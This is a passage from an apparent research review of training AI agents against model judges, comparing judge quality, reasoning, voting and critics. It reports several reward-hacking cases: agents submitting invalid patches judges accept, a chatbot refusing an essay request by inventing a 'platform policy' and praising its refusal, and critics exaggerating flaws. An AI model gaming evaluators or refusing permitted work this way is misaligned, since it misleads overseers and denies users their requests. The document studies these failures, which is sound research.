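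In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write single programs rather than to work as agents. They built their own judge from an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts, labelled by tests, and compared it with two existing judges. The figures are average success rates on four benchmarks, measured by running the programs.

| Reward during training | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
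| None (original model) | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| CodeScaler judge | 38.6% | 43.4% |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 29.3% | 35.1% |

The 14B model improved when trained with judges about half its size. With either existing judge, it finished below the model trained on tests, which is a plateau in Egashira and colleagues' sense. Training with the CodeScaler judge gave better results than training on tests, although the attempts in that judge's training data came only from a smaller model. Zhu and colleagues credit the judge's graded scores, which give the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. In a longer run with more problems, training on SkyworkRM collapsed.

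*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in removing real execution. Its agent could edit files, but whenever it tried to run a program, a model made up the output. At the end, a second model, the judge, predicted the test report and gave a verdict. The judge had 32 billion parameters and saw the tests and the reference solution. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of about 0.27, for a J of 0.50.

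Reinforcement learning with this judge raised a 32-billion-parameter agent from 52.0% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and a 4-billion-parameter agent from 25.6% to 30.0%. These scores come from real tests, so training with a judge that makes many errors still produced some improvement. Sun and colleagues did not train the same agents with rewards from real tests, so it is unknown how much the judge's errors reduced the improvement.

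In a comparison run, the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 updates, the agent's attempts became much shorter because it had learned to submit invalid patches that the judge accepted. The judges in the two runs were the same size and had the same information, so reasoning before the verdict made a large difference, as the judging procedure did in the maths experiments. In a separate test of two judges trained on 4,000 examples, reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

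### Why equally good selectors make unequal rewards

Developers often test a judge by having it pick the best of several patches. Shum and colleagues found that a judge can do well on this test and still fail as a training reward. Two of their early judges raised an agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points when choosing among 32 attempts. When the judges were used as rewards, the agent improved steadily with the first, but training collapsed with the second.

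Selection uses only the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses all of them. Suppose an agent makes four attempts, two of which are correct. Two judges score all four attempts as follows, and the advantages come from the usual formula.

| Attempt | Judge A's score | Advantage | Judge B's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.50 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.27 |
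| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.6 | +0.12 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

Both judges select a correct patch, but judge B discourages the other correct patch more strongly than either wrong one. The average advantage it gives correct patches is +0.12, compared with +0.99 for judge A.

Shum and colleagues propose two further measures, AUC and calibration. Their two judges differed by 0.095 in AUC. Calibration measures how closely scores match success rates. If a judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the patches it scores at 0.7 are correct. The better judge's average calibration error was about a third of the other's.

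AUC probably explains more of the difference than calibration. Their argument for calibration treats the judge's raw score as the reward, but the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a judge is overconfident by the same amount on every attempt at a task, the error cancels. AUC also has a weakness here because it was calculated over many tasks at once. A judge can get a high AUC by recognizing easy tasks, but to be useful in training it must distinguish between attempts at the same task.

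The experiment can't show which difference between the two judges mattered. The better judge was trained on several agents' trajectories from several collections of tasks, with two successes for each failure. The worse judge was trained only on Claude's trajectories from one collection, with four failures for each success.

### Judges that use the program

A web page can run without errors and still have a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen team first tried judging pages from screenshots and source code, with a rubric of about 26 requirements per task. Over 671 tasks, the judge's ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but the judge agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of pages hides these errors in the rankings, but an agent in training is judged on one page at a time.

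When the team used static judges as rewards, the agent learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. The team then built an interactive judge. One model plans clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, a browser carries them out, and another model scores what happened against the rubric, so extra code doesn't help if a menu still fails to open. An agent trained on this reward got higher test scores than those trained on static judges, and its code stayed about the same length.

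In a related experiment, the team used the interactive judge to choose the best of four pages and trained an intermediate version of Qwen-Plus to imitate the chosen pages. This also raised the model's score in a human evaluation, from 78 to 84. Because the experiment used a single round of imitation, it provides less evidence than the reinforcement learning runs about what happens when an agent keeps optimizing for the judge.

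Whole programs built from a written specification are harder to judge, because different programs need different tests. The team used an evaluator agent that turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in programs that didn't start. Some repaired the program before grading it, or dismissed failed tests as unimportant. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but still more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%.

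As a judge, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best program 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the programs that DeepSeek gave passing scores were slightly better on average. They passed 61.1% of the original projects' tests, compared with 59.5% for Qwen's. So a judge that is better at picking the best program may be no better at deciding which programs to accept.

To test this kind of judging in training, the team had a strong in-house model write programs and grade its own work, then trained Qwen 3.6 Turbo to imitate the programs that scored at least 8. This agent reached 23.5 on the benchmark, compared with 11.4 before training and 21.6 after training on the same number of programs chosen at random. Training on all the programs, about twice as many, gave 24.8. The judge's choices therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model.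 The experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

Another of the team's judges, Qwen-Plus, assessed software engineers' replies to a coding assistant rather than the code itself, marking each reply as approval, rejection or neither. Training on these marks raised a model's success on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% when it imitated the same conversations without them. This is a promising task for a weaker model because a judge can recognize that an engineer is annoyed without knowing how to fix the bug. However, the marks were fixed before training, so the model couldn't learn to win the judge's approval.

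### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen team conclude that no fixed reward stays effective as agents become more capable, and that verifiers must improve alongside the agents. Their experiments support the weaker claim that fixed rewards tend to become less effective. Tests that ignored how an agent reached its solution became misleading, as did judges that saw only code and screenshots.

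The experiments don't establish the general claim. The team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, but not with one whose list of patterns stayed fixed, so the contribution of the updates is unknown. The interactive judge did not change during the run, yet it prevented the growth in code length. Zhang's weak tests were also fixed, and false acceptances did not spread, although the agents in that study were small and the programs short.

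More capable agents may still be harder for a fixed judge to assess. Li found that judges accept failures more readily when they come from stronger coding agents, and Zhang reports a similar pattern with large models as judges. These judges separated genuine solutions from false passes fairly well when models of about a billion parameters had written the programs, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.96. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro judged their own or each other's programs, the AUCs were between 0.59 and 0.64. The two sets of programs differ in more than the ability of the models that wrote them, so the comparison suggests that a judge may become outdated as agents improve but doesn't measure how quickly.

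A reward can also fail because of the software around the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic search for better judging instructions that deleted the rubric. It did this because the program then recorded a default rating, which happened to be closer to the reference ratings.

### The missing test of a weaker judge

None of these coding studies trains an agent against a judge shown to be worse at the same task. Shum and colleagues' judge shares its base model with the agent. Zhu and colleagues' smaller judges only return scores, so they have no success rate of their own. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, where true performance fell while the reward rose, the judge had half as many parameters as the agent, but that doesn't show how well it could write the programs itself.

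SWE-World may come closest to training a stronger agent against a weaker judge. Its judge began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The coding version of that model solved only 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified before further training, while the agent solved 52.0% when reinforcement learning began. If the judge's own success rate were similarly low, the agent would have improved under a judge that could rarely do the task itself. But the judge had the reference solution, which a weaker supervisor of new work wouldn't have.

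So we can't yet say whether a coding agent would surpass a weaker judge, level off near the judge's level or learn to exploit it. Developers who have real tests or stronger models have little reason to use a weak judge, so the lack of experiments doesn't suggest that weak judges fail. The experiment would be fairly easy to run on existing benchmarks. A researcher would measure a small model's success rate at fixing bugs, train a stronger agent only on verdicts the small model gives without seeing the reference solutions, and check the agent's patches with hidden tests throughout training. A second run with the hidden tests as the reward would show how much performance the agent lost by learning from the weak judge.

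## Which properties of a judge decide the outcome?

Researchers have two main explanations for why some judges fail sooner in training than others. One is that the gap in ability between the agent and the judge determines how soon and how thoroughly the agent fools the judge. The other is that both depend on the judge's own quality and very little on the agent's ability.

A trainer whose judge works well with a small agent can keep that judge for a much stronger agent if the judge account is right. If the gap account is right, the judge will fail with the stronger agent, so judges have to improve as fast as agents do.

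Earlier results support both accounts. Li found that judges accept more failures from stronger coding agents, which fits the gap account. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a chatbot five times larger than another exploited its reward model no more than the smaller one did, and that larger reward models took longer to exploit. Their results fit the judge account.

Most experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts because they change the gap and the judge together. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning, the agent hacked it sooner. Both accounts predict this result, because the change made the judge worse and also widened the gap between it and the agent. Separating the accounts takes a crossed design, in which more than one agent trains against more than one judge. The gap can then vary while the judge stays the same, and the accounts predict different results.

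### Twelve pairings of agent and judge

Wang ran such an experiment with two small Qwen2.5 agents, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out grade-school maths problems before reinforcement learning. Eight frozen judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read each solution without seeing the correct answer or doing any reasoning of their own. Wang trained each of the 12 agent-judge pairings two to four times, with at least 150 updates per run.

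Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the agent's correct answers at the start, and then tracked the fooled fraction:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the FPR before training, so h is roughly the share of catchable wrong answers that the judge no longer catches. In the table, onset is the number of updates until h reaches 0.3, and depth is the average h over updates 101 to 150.

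The gap is the judge's lead over the agent, measured in log odds:

lead = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Here AUC is measured on that agent's answers, and accuracy is the agent's own success rate. For the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller agent, the lead is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. A larger lead means that the judge is further ahead, but a lead of zero doesn't mean that the two models are equally capable, because the scale compares judging with acting.

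| Judge | Agent | AUC | Lead | Onset | Depth | True accuracy, start → update 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
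| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |

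Before running the decisive cases, Wang chose two comparisons for which the accounts make different predictions. In the first, the 3B Qwen judge led the small agent by 2.4, while the 7B judge led the larger agent by only 1.5. The gap account predicts that the 3B judge will last at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, the 3B judge was fooled 2.6 times sooner and twice as deeply. At Wang's prespecified threshold, h = 0.5, the difference was 3.5-fold. The second comparison, between the 1.5B judge with the small agent and the 3B judge with the larger one, had the same result. In both comparisons, the judge with the higher AUC lasted longer.

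Over all 12 pairings, depth has a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the lead (−0.80 to 0.34). The stronger correlation with AUC seems to favor the judge account, but Wang doesn't claim to have separated the two measures, because the interval for the difference between the correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. They are hard to separate with only two agents because the lead is a function of AUC minus a constant for each agent, so both measures rank any one agent's judges in the same order. Neither measure's correlation with onset is distinguishable from zero.

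A judge's AUC also depends on the agent whose answers it scores. The same 3B Qwen judge has an AUC of 0.844 on the small agent's answers and 0.808 on the larger agent's, and AUC also drops for the other three judges that trained both agents. Explaining the outcome by the judge's AUC therefore already includes some of the gap between agent and judge.

### True accuracy in the same runs

The better judges mainly kept training from lowering held-out accuracy. No pairing of agent and judge gained more than 3.7 points, compared with 5.4 for the larger agent when trained with correct rewards.

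Accuracy on the agent's training attempts would have looked more encouraging to a trainer, since it rose in 11 of the 12 pairings before falling. Wang checked this rise after 50 updates in four pairings and found that it was mostly sharpening, meaning that the agents produced their best guess more often but the guess itself had hardly improved. Runs with correct rewards showed the same sharpening at that stage, so sharpening isn't a sign of hacking.

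The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary mistakes, which an agent can make without being more capable than its judge. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the 7B judge accepted the agent's total of 31 instead of 41. Wang examined 220 such answers. In 127 the agent set up the problem wrongly, in 54 it made an arithmetic slip, and in 28 it misread a quantity.

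Only one pairing had a judge smaller than its agent, and it isn't enough to show how weak judges affect the outcome. The 0.6B judge was about as good at the problems as the 1.5B agent it graded, and it comes from a different generation of Qwen models. The natural comparison is the 1.5B judge with the same agent, but the depth there was already 0.97, so a smaller judge could hardly have produced a worse result. The two pairings had nearly the same onset.

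### Larger agents under the same judge

Changing only the agent tests the gap account more directly. At the 0.3 threshold, Wang's larger agent took longer than the smaller one to fool three of the four judges used to train both, although it was closer to them in ability. At the 0.5 threshold, the larger agent fooled the 7B judge sooner. Perhaps the larger agent's correct answers competed better with its mistakes because they were more common from the start.

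A study with bigger models found no effect of agent size. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and three much stronger models checked its verdicts. Among criteria that the judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, the share that all three stronger models rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three agent sizes.

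Changing the judge made a large difference. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini, the share stayed between 15 and 21% for the 7B agent and did not grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the agent trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the agent trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving. Each setting was run only once, and models produced the reference verdicts, but the contrast is too large for either limitation to explain easily.

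Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2025), according to Wang's summary. They varied the sizes of the agent and the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. The judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was already far larger than the agent. ICLR rejected the paper.

For the agents tested, these results favour the judge account over the gap account. They don't refute the gap account where it matters most, because none of them includes an agent clearly better at the task than its judge. Li's coding agents differed much more in ability than Wang's two agents, and a strong effect of ability may appear only when the difference is that large.

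A judge's size is a useful guide only when comparing models from the same family. In Wang's table, the larger judge in each family resisted the small agent better, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, depth ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

### Reasoning before the verdict

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, seems at first to show that whether a judge reasons matters far more than its size. Chatbot replies have no answer key, so the study used the large model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold" judge to score them from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores, some directly and some after reasoning. They then trained chatbots on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 updates. The table gives each small judge's agreement with the gold judge before the chatbot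 training, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Chatbot's score from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned without copying | 85.1 | Collapsed |
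| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Collapsed |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot did well when trained with the 4B reasoning judge and badly with the 14B judge, although the 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more closely. So agreement on a fixed set of replies did not predict which judge would be better for training. Longer reasoning helped. Judges that copied reasoning traces averaging 43 tokens led to worse hacking than judges whose traces averaged 200, which did worse than judges whose traces averaged nearly 1,000.

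The gold judge gave the chatbot high scores for refusing users' requests. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits worth changing, the chatbot refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade writing essays. It then wrote an end-of-reply marker, praised its own refusal and invented a policy banning what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 replies they read. Repeated changes to the judge's instructions didn't help.

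The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the study. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by GPT-4.1, the chatbot reached 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The chatbot's gold score had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then rose sharply, presumably when it learned the trick.

So the reasoning judges did not prevent hacking. They copied the gold judge so well that whatever fooled them fooled the gold judge too. This would explain why copying the gold judge's reasoning was essential, and why a judge that reasoned on its own did little better than one that didn't reason. Evidence that reasoning makes judges more robust has to come from experiments with real ground truth. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge and the SWE-World judge that accepted invalid patches provide some evidence, since in both cases the same model did better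 when it reasoned first.

A judge's reasoning may help only if it is good. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, asked judges for a short critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the agents did best when the critique came after the verdict and so couldn't influence it. The advantage was clearest with a 3-billion-parameter judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique, which then steers its verdict.

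### Fit to the task

Training a judge on the kind of work it will grade often helps. This training was the difference between the good and bad 8B judges in OpenWebRL, and the better SWE-RM judge had learned from a wider range of agents. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a Qwen3 4B judge that reasoned but had no such training produced only limited improvement.

Specialized training can also create new weaknesses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to check maths answers against a reference. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the agent's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. When trained on hard problems, the agent exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three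 runs and the original in one.

A judge can also apply the wrong standard accurately. About 90% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical criteria rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or irrelevant material. After the agent was trained with the stronger judge, the three reference models preferred its answers to the untrained agent's on 86% of questions when they used the criteria. When they judged overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the untrained agent's answers on 78%. The trained agent's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

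### When more accurate verdicts don't help

An agent can learn more from a judge even when the judge's verdicts become less accurate, because training depends on differences within a group of attempts. Suppose a user asks for a table at 7:00, and the agent books one for 7:30 in one attempt and 9:00 in another. If the judge accepts both, they get the same reward, but if it rates them 8 and 5 out of 10, training favors the 7:30 booking.

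Zhang and colleagues tested this with agents of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters that answered medical and scientific questions. The judges either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the trained agents.

| | Judge: Qwen2.5 3B | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ratings, compared with true/false | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | Lower in all 4 settings |
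| Agents that did better with ratings | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

With either judge, then, the format that usually gave more accurate verdicts usually produced worse agents. Ratings produced fewer tied rewards in all eight settings and were more stable in seven, meaning that the judge was more likely to give the same verdict when asked again. Fewer ties and greater stability don't explain the difference between the judges, though, since both judges benefited from them.

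The gains were small, at most about three points out of 100. The mismatch may also be partly due to how the researchers measured accuracy, since they compared the ratings with yes-or-no labels, which leave out much of the information a rating adds.

Accuracy and usefulness both fell when the judge graded all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time. Its verdicts became less accurate in seven of eight settings, ties became more common in seven, and the agents did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The 3B judge also became more lenient, especially toward criteria near the top of the list.

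### Predicting the outcome before training

A trainer choosing a judge wants to predict how well it will work. Wang looked for a better predictor than AUC by screening eight candidates on the first eight pairings. The best predictor was the calibration slope, which measures how steeply an answer's chance of being right rises with the judge's score. Its correlation with depth was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then froze the prediction formula and tested it on three new judges.

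The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three correctly. The slope's average error in predicting depth was 0.19, about twice that of AUC. Three judges are too few to settle the comparison, since a random predictor would order all three correctly one time in six. But a predictor chosen as the best of eight candidates on eight data points was always likely to look better than it is. AUC on the agent's own answers remains the best-supported simple predictor of how deeply an agent will fool a judge, though the evidence comes from only one kind of problem and from judges that don't reason.

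Lyu and colleagues expect the agent to first exploit the mistake with the highest exposure, which is how often the agent already makes the mistake multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. AUC doesn't identify which mistake that will be. With 256 answers per update, a mistake that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards per update, while one that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns about one.

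They tested the prediction on 14 known tricks, such as answering with a single symbol or claiming that the answer is correct. The agent exploited a trick in 12 of 36 main runs. The last column gives the chance that each measure ranks an exploited trick above an unexploited one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Measured before training | First exploited trick ranked highest | Ranking of exploited above unexploited |
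|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate for the trick | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the agent uses the trick | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

A judge's overall accuracy predicted the outcome less well than guessing, because the agent tended to exploit the more accurate judges. High average accuracy is weak evidence of how a judge will score rare, strange answers, which are the kind the agent learned to produce.

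The test favoured the prediction because the researchers had taught the agent the tricks by fine-tuning it on examples. Without this fine-tuning, the agent used any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for exploitation to begin. Exposure also requires a list of tricks to look for, and nobody would have listed the invented policies that Liu and colleagues' chatbot discovered after hundreds of updates.

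Two studies of checking programs, which are simpler than model judges, also find that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two patches that removed the same number of a checker's errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Hacking was worse when the checker accepted the same mistake on many prompts, since an agent rewarded for a mistake on one prompt becomes more likely to make it on others.

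*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that errors did no harm if they left the ranking of answers unchanged, and a language-model judge's errors were of this kind. An audit before training predicted each run's outcome from whether the checker overrated or underrated work and how often it would select the wrong answer.

Any such audit describes the agent before training. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted one common trick and one that the judge accepted more often. In three of them, the agent exploited the common trick first and later switched to the more accepted one, as the three-kinds example predicts. The more accepted trick's exposure had been low before training.

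## What keeps a weak judge's reward useful for longer?

No trainer can list in advance every mistake an agent might learn, so the reward has to stay informative as the agent's work changes. In the three-kinds example, the agent drifts toward convincing failures only if the judge accepts them more often than correct work. A remedy has to remove or reverse that difference, or end training before it matters. Making the judge stricter may not do this, because it can lower the acceptance rate of correct work more than that of convincing failures.

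### More evidence for the judge

Judges accept some failures because the trajectory doesn't show them. Suppose a user asks a phone agent to take two photos. The last screenshot shows the camera, which looks much the same after one photo as after two. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second agent to check the result. A general-purpose model, the reasoner, turns the task into a checking task, such as finding the new photos. The second agent, the evaluator, then opens the gallery on the same phone, and the reasoner compares what the evaluator found with a summary of the original attempt.

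This works only if checking a task is easier than doing it. Dai and colleagues gave V-Droid, their usual evaluator, both the checking tasks and the original tasks on three phone benchmarks. It completed 64 to 67% of the checking tasks but only 28 to 54% of the original ones, and checking took about half as many steps.

Across three phone agents, ProRe's verdicts were right 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read trajectories. The rates below, calculated from the published shares of each kind of error, show what each part of the method added.

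| Procedure | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probing | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Probing, with a simple rule for what to check | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Reasoner plans the checks | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Reasoner also compares summaries of attempt and check | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Several rounds of checking | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Probing alone made the judge reject more successes as well as more failures, presumably because the evaluator sometimes missed evidence. Compared with the judge without probing, the full method accepted a third as many failures and slightly more successes, the combination that prevents drift.

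A weak judge would gain less from probing. When GPT-4o replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 85.0%, below the 88.8% the method achieved without probing. Replacing the evaluator with a 4-billion-parameter model had a similar effect. Dai and colleagues suggest using one model as both agent and evaluator, so that the checks improve as the agent does. But if that model misunderstands an app, it may make the same mistake in both the attempt and the check.

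ProRe costs about 6 cents per task, so the 43,200 verdicts of a typical OpenWebRL run would cost about $2,600 instead of $545. Every phone or browser would also have to stay open until the evaluator had finished. Dai and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, but they let V-Droid retry each task until ProRe accepted an attempt. This raised its success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%, 3.9 points more than with other judges. That shows ProRe is better at selecting attempts, but a judge that selects well can still fail as a reward.

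Making the agent collect the evidence takes fewer resources. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained phone agents to finish each task by submitting a few step numbers from their own history. The judge sees only those steps, each consisting of an action and the screen that followed it. Software copies them from the log, so the agent can't reword them. The agent may also take extra actions to create proof, such as opening the list of transactions after recording an expense. The judge is instructed to assume that anything the evidence doesn't show didn't happen. Relevant evidence earns a reward of 0.2, and proven success earns another 0.8.

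The agents first imitated attempts by two larger models and then learned from the judge's rewards. The table gives success rates on 138 test tasks.

| Agent | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The best agent, Qwen3 8B, gained 9.4 points (13 tasks) from reinforcement learning and matched DeepSeek V3.1, one of the models it had imitated. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, is far larger than any of these agents, and another language model scored the test. Cai and colleagues didn't train an agent with a judge that read whole trajectories, so it is unclear how much the submitted evidence contributed to the gain.

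A weakness of the method is that the agent chooses what its judge sees. An agent that books the right table and then accidentally cancels it could submit only the confirmation page. By the end of training, the agents submitted about 1.5 steps on average, so such an omission would be easy to miss. Adding the final screen automatically would catch this case, but not every submission that leaves out relevant steps.

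### Stricter verdicts

*ZeroGUI* accepts a trajectory as successful only if its judge's repeated votes are unanimous. It also hides the agent's own messages from the judge, because an agent may claim a success it didn't achieve. Both precautions guard against false acceptances, which did more damage than false rejections in the paper's experiments. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks with scripted checks, the full method raised the success rates of two 7-billion-parameter agents by 14% and 63% relative to their starting values. The method also generates its own training tasks, so these gains don't isolate the effect of voting.

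If the votes are independent, requiring n acceptances raises both of the judge's rates to the nth power:

TPR_n = TPRⁿ, FPR_n = FPRⁿ

Repeated votes by one model are rarely independent. The model reads the same screenshots with the same instructions each time, and only the randomness in its reasoning changes. A judge that doesn't check the date will miss a wrong date on every vote. The table compares two cases for a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3. In the first, its errors are independent. In the second, it always accepts one failure in five and accepts each of the rest with a probability of 12.5% per vote.

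| Acceptances required | TPR | FPR, independent | J, independent | FPR, shared | J, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

When errors are independent, a second vote raises J, but further votes lower it because the TPR falls more than the FPR does. When errors are shared, even the second vote lowers J, because the TPR keeps falling while the FPR can't fall below 0.20.

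Unanimity can also speed up drift. The next table applies two voting rules to the judge in the three-kinds example, with independent votes.

| Rule | Accepts correct | Accepts convincing failures | Peak true success | k at which convincing failures catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 80% | 95% | 87% | 20 |
| Two of three votes | 90% | 99% | 91% | 31 |
| All three votes | 51% | 86% | 72% | 9 |

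Requiring three unanimous votes to accept a booking rejects almost every plain mistake, but it also rejects nearly half of the correct bookings and still passes most of the convincing failures. The gap by which acceptance of convincing failures exceeds that of correct bookings grows from 15 points to 35, whereas a majority rule narrows it to 10. Unanimity works well when the judge's false acceptances are random errors that a second reading would correct, but it is a poor choice when the judge consistently favours some kind of wrong work. Votes from different models would help to the extent that the models miss different errors, but Zhou's maths agent learned wrong answers that several models all accepted.

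### An opponent for the agent

Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the maths experiment in which a Gemini agent had learned to impersonate its judge. The critic reads the agent's solution and writes a short objection, and the judge reads both before it votes. If the agent receives a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r. One model plays both agent and critic under different instructions and learns from both roles.

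With the critic, validation accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under the judge alone and 77.3% with verifiable rewards. Taking those two figures as the lower and upper references, the performance gap recovered is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

If the lower reference is instead the judge's own 66.7%, training with a critic recovered 75% of the gap and training without one recovered 56%. The two-point gain at the peak is small, and it comes from comparing four pooled debate runs with different settings to three runs without a critic. The more important difference is that after the peak, accuracy fell under the judge alone but stayed near its peak with the critic. With the critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also stayed about the same.

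Unlike a stricter judge, a critic adapts as the agent improves. Any trick that wins over the judge lowers the critic's reward, so training pushes the critic to expose it. Preliminary runs support this explanation, since critics that weren't trained alongside the agent did no better than having no critic.

The critic's rewards don't depend on honesty, though. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end. It learned to point out steps the agent had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues describe critics that used bold text and capitals and insisted that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Without a length limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, and the agent's accuracy collapsed. This would be expected, because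 a judge that rejects everything has a J of zero. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept training stable but leave less room to explain a subtle error.

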